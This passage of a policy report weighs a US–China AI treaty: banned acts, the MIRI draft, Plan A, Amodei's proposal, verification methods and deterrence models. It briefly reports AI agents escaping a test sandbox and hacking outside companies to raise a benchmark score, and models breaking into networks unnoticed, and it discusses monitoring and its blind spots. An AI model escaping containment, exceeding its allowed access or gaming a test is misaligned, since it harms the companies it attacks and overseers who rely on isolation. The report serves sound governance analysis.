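Sceptics say that the governments have agreed only to things that require them to give up almost nothing. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. Liu calls the trade boards "a management device" and says that they exclude the hardest questions, including AI.

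Communication channels can also fail when governments need them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Biden and Xi later began a dialogue on AI, but it lapsed after one meeting.

The sceptics describe more accurately what the two governments have agreed so far. The Reykjavik summit, a hopeful precedent for talks that fail, broke down over a particular condition after Reagan's and Gorbachev's experts had spent a night agreeing on numbers. By contrast, Trump and Xi have not yet reported a proposal precise enough to disagree about. The hopeful view could still prove right, because the dialogue is new and officials who compare their tests of advanced models would have to start defining which models are dangerous.

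The presidents' next chance is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump said on December 5 that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). In July, sources told the South China Morning Post that Washington was trimming the agenda and saw the summit as a setting for the two men to meet (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). Trade may take up much of their time, since they still have to complete tariff cuts and decide the future of a truce that runs until January 10. One of the summit's themes is "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone", according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026).

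## What an agreement would have to prohibit

Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has publicly named an activity that both countries would give up. A treaty could forbid doing research that leads to stronger AI, training new models, releasing them, or connecting them to outside computers. Banning an earlier step leaves more time to respond to a breach, but it tends to stop more useful work.

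### Four acts a treaty could forbid

| Act | A typical breach | When the ban acts | Useful activity it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A team finds a way to train equally good models with a third of the computing | Before anyone knows how to build the system | Much of computer science, including work that makes AI cheaper |
| Training | A company runs thousands of chips for weeks to produce a forbidden model | Before the system exists | Better models for medicine, science and business |
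| Release | A company sells access to a model or publishes its weights | After the system exists, but before the public has it | Sales and public use, though not the developer's own use |
| Connection | An engineer plugs in a cable or changes a network setting | Just before the system can reach other machines | Online agents, and most of the ways companies use models internally |

A ban on release is closest to what American legislators are considering. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. A ban only on release would not have covered the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face in July.

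Most treaty drafts restrict training and the chips it needs, because training a model takes far more equipment than running one. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion *tokens*, the fragments of words that language models read, would take about a week on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 2025 prices, those chips would cost about $300 million. The finished model would fit in the memory of two such chips, which cost about $60,000, and could be connected to the internet with a cable in a few seconds.

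*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments stop "before dangerous AI systems have been trained". Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control every copy of it as well as every new training run. Inspectors would also find it much easier to check that nobody was creating a new model than that an existing one was not doing dangerous work.

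### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely, but people could keep using existing models.

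The United States and China would govern the agreement through a two-member council, which other powers might join later. The council could act only if both countries agreed, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body that set the detailed rules. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Because both countries would have a veto, neither could rewrite the rules alone, which addresses part of the Soviet complaint about the Baruch Plan. However, one country could also block an urgent change indefinitely.

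**Training.** The draft limits how many *floating-point operations* (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer shows its code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
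| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³, to improve a model that is older than the treaty | Prohibited |

A common estimate is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token. The 100-billion-parameter model would therefore need

6 × (100 billion parameters) × (10 trillion tokens) = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is six times the limit, so nobody could legally train it. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens would need 4.8 × 10²² operations, about a twentieth of the limit. A developer could train it only with the inspectors' permission.

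The limit is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. GPT-5 took 66 times the limit, according to a speculative estimate by Epoch AI. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models that exceeded the limit. Many of these models have open weights, so Scher and colleagues don't try to stop people from using them and forbid only large amounts of further training.

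An agreement would ideally limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can, however, calculate in advance how many operations the training will take, and an inspector can compare that figure with the number of chips and how long they ran.

**Chips.** Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could visit. With 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach the level that requires permission and two years to reach the prohibited level. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all groups of chips above the 16-H100 limit. Big data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned, but the owners of smaller groups might have to move them. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the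 data centre. This looks practical because so few companies make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 percent of the market, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

The limit of 16 chips offers much less protection against a dangerous model that already exists. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters, so a thief could run a stolen copy on 16 chips, which the draft leaves unmonitored.

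**Research.** A fixed limit on operations gets weaker as researchers learn to achieve more with each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a little under four years after GPT-5's release, a developer could match it without exceeding the limit. Progress can also be much faster. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own. In a more recent example, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5, although distillation may have helped.

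The draft therefore bans research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, into training spread across many small sites, and into more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a ban is enforceable because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments would interview these researchers, track where they worked and reward whistleblowers.

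The main American precedent for the draft's research ban is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The ban is probably also the easiest part of the draft for a determined government to break, because a small team with a new idea leaves less evidence than a data centre.

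### What could go wrong with the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. The agreement would also deprive people of useful AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and give governments powers they could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be intolerable. They add that if somebody built a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, as few as one to ten people might control it, which would threaten freedom more than the inspections would.

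Another weakness is that the chips would still exist, so a country that abandoned the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly, before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided that this extra safety wasn't clearly worth losing the useful work the chips could do. They also warn that developers may find ways to make AI more capable without relying as much on large training runs.

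In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was enough to control training, because existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up AI research by much. In 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, and two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended test network. If models like these already count as dangerous, then by Scher and colleagues' own argument a ban on training is no longer enough. Governments would also need rules about where existing models run and what they can reach.

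### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, makes a less restrictive proposal. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the proposal "Plan A" and describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

In the scenario, the two countries reach a pact in 2029. From 2030 to 2035 they let AI advance only to the level of top human experts. They then pause until 2040 while researchers improve safety, and resume development afterwards. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* contrasts this with "Plan S", the group's name for a complete pause.

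Plan A deliberately creates the kind of system that Scher and colleagues want to prevent, because it relies on AI to do much of the safety research. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes the stages. Developers would first have independently trained AIs monitor one another while teams of people tried to defeat the safeguards. They would then build expert-level AIs that were honest and cooperative, though not yet guaranteed to behave well in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs would work on new AI designs that people could understand better or prove safe. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely.

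This approach could shorten the pause considerably if it worked. But AI at the level of top human experts includes systems that can hack as well as the best humans, and developers would be running vast numbers of copies. Plan A would therefore need strong isolation rules as well as limits on training. A limit based on ability is also harder to apply than one based on operations, since developers may not discover that a model surpasses human experts until they have trained it.

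The MIRI draft would forbid people to publish the most sensitive research, while Plan A would have countries share data about their research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the pact as a way to give both countries time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other is cutting corners. Openness would help with that, but countries that had not joined could also learn dangerous methods from the shared research.

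Semafor reports that critics who want faster progress have attacked Plan A for assuming that superintelligence would be disastrous. Kokotajlo is pessimistic for a different reason, answering when asked in the interview for an overall view, "No, we are not going to solve these problems in time."

### Amodei's plan for American law

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The commentator Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee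 Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. The letter therefore doesn't endorse a ban on research, training, release or connection to the internet.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). An American law would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one.

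The waiting period would restrict how a company used a finished model on its own computers, so it would isolate the model only briefly and partially. Engineers would break the rule if, on the thirtieth day, they let the new model write training code for its successor. An evaluator inside the company might notice, but a foreign government probably would not. The rule would have little effect on customers, because they could use the model in the meantime.

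The wait would not delay advanced AI by much. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from the group's own model, with wide uncertainty, and they assume the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait. If the company keeps it up, Lifland expects it to delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

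Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risks very small. He calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would pursue coordination with China while keeping chip export controls. Lifland thinks the safety work will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States can't do it safely without an agreement with China. He wants an immediate American pause to buy time and show China that the offer of a deal is serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, which supports a delay of some months but not of many years.

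David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks, quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), argues that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits, especially if they sell only one family of models. He says the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are building. Safety advocates have long replied that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

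A limit counted in operations would meet much of Sacks's objection. A business that adapted a 100-billion-parameter model with a billion tokens of its own documents would use about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, far below the level at which the MIRI draft requires permission. Amodei's plan instead depends on a regulator deciding which models are at the "frontier". Leaving out small models would miss the danger the safety advocates describe, but including them would impose the costs Sacks fears. Anthropic would gain from rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, but that doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

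### Drafting a ban on connection

The simplest ban on connection would be:

> No party shall connect a dangerous AI to the internet.

An army could keep a dangerous AI off the internet and still put it on a classified network that controlled weapons. To prevent that, the treaty would have to forbid links to any computer outside the building where the AI runs. Armed forces would probably resist such a rule. Scher and colleagues faced a similar problem with military data centres. They would let foreign inspectors see less of the most sensitive sites, but admit that other countries might think this unfair.

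Supervised access, in which a company might let an AI use the internet while employees approved each action, is another difficult case. Allowing it would preserve a lot of useful work, but its safety would depend on how carefully the employees read what they approved, which a treaty can't specify. Banning it as well would be simpler. Researchers would then have to test the most capable models on simulated networks, even though tests there may underestimate what the models can do.

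The word "connect" also implies a decision. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, after escaping from a locked test environment. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and nobody had chosen to connect them to the internet. The treaty would therefore have to require each country to keep its systems isolated, so that an escape counted as a breach. But a government that would be blamed for an honest accident might hide it, and if the treaty excused accidents, a government that cheated could claim to have had one. Requiring governments to report an escape within hours would at least let an honest one show that it was not cheating.

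Staff who relay an AI's answers are harder to deal with. If the treaty forbade them to take anything out of the building, nobody could use the AI. But without any limit, a hundred clerks could copy the AI's commands onto outside computers all day, and a camera pointed at the screen could do it faster. The parties might limit how much text could leave, for example to a million characters a day. At that rate, stealing the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about 2,700 years, but a description of a weakness in the internet's cryptography could get out in a single day.

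The word "dangerous" causes the most trouble, because developers often don't know what a model can do until they have tested it. A company could honestly connect a new model in the belief that it was harmless, or avoid testing it so as not to find out. The MIRI draft deals with a similar problem by treating any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A ban on connection could likewise cover every new model above a certain size until somebody showed that it was safe. A better version might read:

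> This clause covers every AI model trained with more than an agreed number of operations after this treaty takes effect. Until both parties accept that such a model is safe to connect, each party shall keep it on computers that have no link to any machine outside a single declared building, and shall limit the output that people carry out of that building to an agreed amount.

This closes most of the gaps but has serious drawbacks. A company could spend billions of dollars on a model and be unable to sell access to it until a rival government agreed. China and the United States could each delay the other's products for commercial reasons. Many companies would stop training models above the limit, so the ban would prevent much of the useful activity it was supposed to protect, though governments might continue training for military reasons. Inspectors would also need to know about every large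 training run to determine which models the treaty covered, so even a ban on connecting models to the internet would require them to track chips.

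## Whether a breach could be detected in time

To enforce a ban on connecting dangerous AI to the internet, each government would have to know where the other's systems were and notice when one was connected. Governments already have good ways to find large data centres, but much weaker ways to spot a new cable or a changed network setting, and they might have only days to do it.

### What inspectors could observe

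| What inspectors watch | What exists now | What is only proposed | Would it reveal a secret connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Company records that identify the owners of most chips | A register that follows each chip from the factory to a data centre | No |
| Power use | Satellite images and electricity records | Meters that show what kind of work the chips are doing | No |
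| Data-centre visits | Cameras and guards, working for the owner | Foreign inspectors with constant access | Perhaps, if they check every link |
| Records of chip use | Companies' own monitoring, and secure areas on some chips | Proof that a foreign government could trust | Sometimes |
| Network links | Ordinary traffic monitoring | A recording device that both sides trust | Yes, on the links it covers |
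| Staff | Intelligence sources and whistleblowers | Interviews and auditors under a treaty | Yes, if somebody knows and speaks in time |

Chips are easiest to track when they are new. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements. (GPUs are the type of chip that does most AI work.) Like Scher and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need, so inspectors would have few places to watch. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

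Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and the ones it found held 15 percent of the chips.

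A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually pick it out because it needs far more cooling equipment than an ordinary building of its size. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling units as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records have the same weakness, since 100 chips use about as much power as a medium-sized business. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

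A government could also hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that 100,000 H100s could run on the seabed, but that technicians would struggle to make the constant repairs that large training runs need. Other countries could look for such a site by watching the ships that lay power cables and the few firms that make suitable pressure vessels. A site in a disused mine would be easier to maintain, and its builders could disguise the construction as mining.

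Inspectors can learn more once they are inside a known data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that two countries could jointly monitor a data centre's gates within two years, with the kind of fences and cameras owners already have. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors constant physical access at first, because methods of checking chips from a distance are at an early stage. Some of those methods depend on software updates, which a chip's owner could decline to install.

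Inspectors learn less about the work itself from power readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an inspector with a perfectly reliable meter and an operator who controls everything else, including how efficiently the chips run and how much power they use when idle. In that case, the inspector can't confirm from the meter alone that the declared work took place. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a finer measurement, the electric current flowing into a chip, but only on one Nvidia H200 in a laboratory.

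The chips could also produce evidence. The H100 has a secure area that its owner can't tamper with, and a developer could use it to prove facts about a job without revealing the model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this technology needs more research before governments can rely on it, partly because existing versions don't cover jobs spread across several chips. Companies already screen their customers' requests for forbidden uses. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), they could easily screen for another, but would find it much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything.

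The network is the most useful thing to watch when checking for breaches of a ban on connecting an AI to the internet. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute *hashes* of all the data passing through, which are short codes that change if the data changes. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. The inspectors could later choose some hashes at random and have a secure facility check the matching data.

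If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding one. If only one in a million were false, the chance would be about 0.3 percent, so a single short message might well go unnoticed. Nobody has built the device yet, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would work only if the data centre had no other link to the outside, and inspectors would have to watch the building to establish that.

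Inspectors may learn from people about breaches that instruments miss. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would let them interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. This might expose secret research, because few people can do it. In 2025 the head of an Amazon AI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a leading model with a huge computing budget. But any competent network engineer could connect a finished model to the internet, and inspectors could hardly track them all.

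### Why a connection is harder to see than a training run

A company that trains a leading model runs thousands of chips in one place for weeks or months. Satellites can photograph the building, the electricity company can measure the load, and hundreds of people may know about the project. Connecting the finished model to the internet changes none of this, because the chips draw the same power whether the model's answers go to a screen in the same building or to a computer abroad.

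The model also needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so it doesn't have to stay where its developer trained it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty, thinks that monitoring every small group of chips able to run a dangerous model may be prohibitively difficult. The draft leaves groups of 16 H100-equivalent chips unmonitored, and a million missing chips of that power would make 62,500 such groups.

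Barnett adds that governments might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres even if they were keeping to the agreement. A rival would then have to guess whether a data centre held an AI connected to the internet or only ordinary military secrets.

Other countries might notice the effects instead. If a connected AI attacked a bank, the bank's security staff might see unusual traffic. But the organisations that Anthropic contacted after its models broke into their systems had not noticed the break-ins. A victim that did notice an attack might not know whether it came from a banned AI or human hackers.

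### When inspection is itself a danger

Governments seldom try to solve these problems by letting inspectors look at everything, because an inspection that shows whether a state is cheating may also show its rival how to attack it (Coe and Vaynman, 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*).

In one model of arms control, one state might secretly arm and a second wants to check. Inspectors must see enough that the first state would probably be caught if it cheated, but not so much that the second would do better by using the information against the first than by keeping the agreement. If the least access that would reassure the second state is more than the first can safely give, no agreement is possible, even though both would save money by not arming.

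Coe and Vaynman show that the need to detect cheating would never by itself prevent an agreement. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile, however tempting it had been.

A clear example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. American intelligence couldn't tell from outside whether Iraq had given up its banned weapons. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore wanted to enter Saddam's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the security office also protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had already placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspections even though it had suspended its weapons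 programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this problem. That is hard to establish because it assumes that the United States invaded mainly to end the weapons programmes. The evidence that Saddam feared inspections would endanger him is stronger, since it includes recordings of his meetings.

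The same problem affected arms talks between the two world wars. Governments could limit large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could see the work. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections of factories that could switch from civilian to military planes. Britain refused such inspections, partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were.

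American officials had a similar experience while negotiating the INF Treaty. They first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides agreed on narrower checks, including the sensor at Votkinsk that identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals' objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting the country. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), a summary of Vaynman's later book, says that changes of leadership can make such agreements possible.

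With their "dead zone", Vaynman and Volpe apply the same reasoning to AI. An inspector in a data centre might learn how a model works, how to steal its weights or what the army uses it for. To enforce a ban on connecting a model to the internet, inspectors would need to know every route by which data enters or leaves the building, and that is the information a foreign hacker would most want.

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could help. Governments could use a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, although each would have to trust that the other had not planted spies in the inspection team. They could develop better ways to monitor each other from outside, as they did when they used satellites to monitor missiles. Or they could become more open generally, so that inspectors had fewer secrets to discover, but neither China nor the American AI companies are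 likely to do that for the sake of a treaty.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that, like the missile sensor, would provide the answer to one question and reveal as little else as possible. But inspectors would still have to search the building for other links, which could expose the secrets the device is meant to protect.

### How much monitoring deters cheating

Imperfect monitoring can be enough to deter cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how good monitoring has to be for a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. Each country can secretly keep developing during the pause. The table gives their payoffs, with the leader's first.

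| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and each gets 1.0. The payoffs are illustrative. Gan assumes survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one breaks out successfully. Gan says no evidence guides these two values. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

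Suppose that one country keeps the agreement and the other considers cheating. If its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 from the resulting race. If not, the cheat gets 3.2. Call the chance of timely detection q. Cheating is no better than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement when

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q = 2.5,

which gives q = 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. So little is enough because a cheat has much more to lose than to gain. Compared with keeping the agreement, a successful breakout gains 0.7, while getting caught costs 1.5.

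The chance of detection depends on how intensive the monitoring is and how much time it has. Gan measures intensity, m, as the average number of findings a month that monitoring would yield if a breach were under way. The *response window*, w, is the number of months in which a finding still helps. The chance of at least one finding in that time is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32 percent, m has to be at least

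ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader, and has less left to learn as it gets closer. With a 12-month window, the monthly detection rate, m, has to be at least 0.032. At that rate, discovering a breach would take 31 months on average.

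The countries also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Gan sets the price of monitoring at 27 for each unit of m, the number of findings a month, so neither country would pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. That is more than the 0.032 they need, so an agreement is possible.

Monitoring can deter a breakout without being likely to stop one. With just enough monitoring to deter a rational government, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. It might cheat because it valued victory more than Gan assumes, or because it misjudged the odds. To limit the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent, the other country would need 0.19 findings a month by Gan's formula, more than three times what the two countries would pay for.

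### Whether the threat to respond is credible

Monitoring deters a cheat only if the cheat believes that its rival will respond. In Gan's example the rival will respond, because its payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and only 0.6 if it waits. Restarting recovers strategic value worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2, where 0.6 is the chance of surviving the race and 0.5 is the rival's share of control. It also adds 0.6 in development costs and a loss of 0.2 from the more dangerous race, a total of 0.8, so the rival gains 0.4 overall.

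The threat to respond to a breach by racing weakens as the race gets more dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were above 53 percent instead of 40, and the other numbers stayed the same, the rival would do better to wait than to race. A government considering cheating could work this out, and then no amount of monitoring would deter it. Fear of catastrophe makes governments want an agreement, but enough of it can make them unwilling to enforce one by racing.

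Gan also tests a much more dangerous scenario, in which a race that starts immediately has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, neither monitoring nor threats can hold the agreement together. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough that the threat to start one is credible. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

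### Why the window shrinks

During Gan's pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. The country that is behind stays the same distance behind. But if it cheats later in the pause, it has more compute and needs less time to catch up, so monitoring has to detect the breach faster.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed a month | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
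|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile when its value falls below the 1.0 that each country would get from a race. This happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months. After that, the countries could still deter each other with enough monitoring, but they would rather race than pay for it.

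The agreement lasts longer if cooperation becomes more valuable, for example if the follower also agrees to do as much safety research as the leader and inspectors can check that it does. Gan estimates that this would cut the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, raising the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating would be less tempting and each country would pay for more monitoring, so the agreement would last until month 25.5.

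Cheaper monitoring helps more. At half the price, the countries would buy twice as much, and the agreement would last until month 31.8. The remaining 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause would be too short for a cheating country to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. At double the price, the countries would never sign. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after a breach was found, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

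More evenly matched countries have less time to detect a breach. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at Gan's original price the agreement could not begin. China has much less compute than the United States, so the original example fits better for now. But if China built or bought enough chips to close that gap, an agreement would be harder to sustain even if China's models were no better.

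Gan's dates depend on numbers nobody has measured. The model's monitoring cost includes money and staff but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. Although the follower can overtake the paused leader in Gan's example, the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after it restarts. A breakout is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The conclusion that the window shrinks is more secure, because it requires only that compute keeps growing while the models stay the same. Plan A would have to account for the shrinking window during its five-year pause.

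### Three days instead of twelve months

Gan's model concerns a country that secretly resumes development and needs months to benefit from it. A country that secretly connected a finished system might need much less time. The calculation below is original to this report and applies Gan's formula to that case.

Suppose that a connected system would give its owner a decisive advantage in three days, or 0.1 month. With the same payoffs, monitoring would have to yield

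0.383 / 0.1 = 3.8 findings a month.

That is about 69 times the 0.056 that the countries would pay for, and it would cost each of them 103 units to protect a gain of 1.5. With a window of a week, they would need about 30 times what they would pay for, and with a window of a month, about seven times.

The three days are an assumption. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network within hours, so an AI can do a lot in three days. But taking over one company's network is far from disarming a country, and a connected system might need months to gain a decisive advantage, or might never gain one. The payoffs might also differ, since a country that caught its rival could connect its own finished system instead of restarting years of research.

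Monitoring could also cost far less than Gan assumes. Inspectors who visit once a month have little chance of catching a three-day breach, and enough visits to catch one reliably would be absurdly expensive. A device that watched a data centre's cables all the time might raise the alarm within minutes, and it would cost the same whether or not anyone cheated. If the two countries trusted it, such a device might be good enough for the buildings they knew about, but it would not detect a copy of the model running on 16 chips somewhere else.

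The response also has to fit within the three-day window. If a government needed two days to decide what to do and do it, the monitoring would have only one day to find the breach and would have to yield 11.5 findings a month.

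## What could be done about a breach

A government that caught its rival connecting a dangerous AI to the internet would still need an effective response, and might have only a day or two to carry it out. It could try to punish the other country afterwards, or try to reverse the breach by getting the AI off the internet and removing any copies. Or it could have acted earlier to prevent the breach, by making an attempt impossible or so likely to fail that nobody tried. Governments usually punish treaty violations, but punishment is poorly suited to this kind of breach.

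### When punishment deters

The threat of punishment can deter a ruler who expects to lose but survive, because other countries could still take something from them. It won't work on a ruler who expects an AI connected to the internet to win outright, because defeated rivals couldn't punish anyone.

Real rulers would be less certain, and the penalty needed to deter them would depend on how likely they thought the AI was to win. As an invented example, suppose a ruler values outright victory at 10, and other countries impose a penalty whenever the AI fails to win. If the ruler gives the AI a 10 percent chance of winning, a penalty of about 1.1 would make the breach a bad bet. At 50 percent, the penalty would have to be 10, and at 90 percent, it would have to be 90. Deterring an overconfident ruler might take a threat so large that nobody could carry it out.

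Tan compares the race to strong AI with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than
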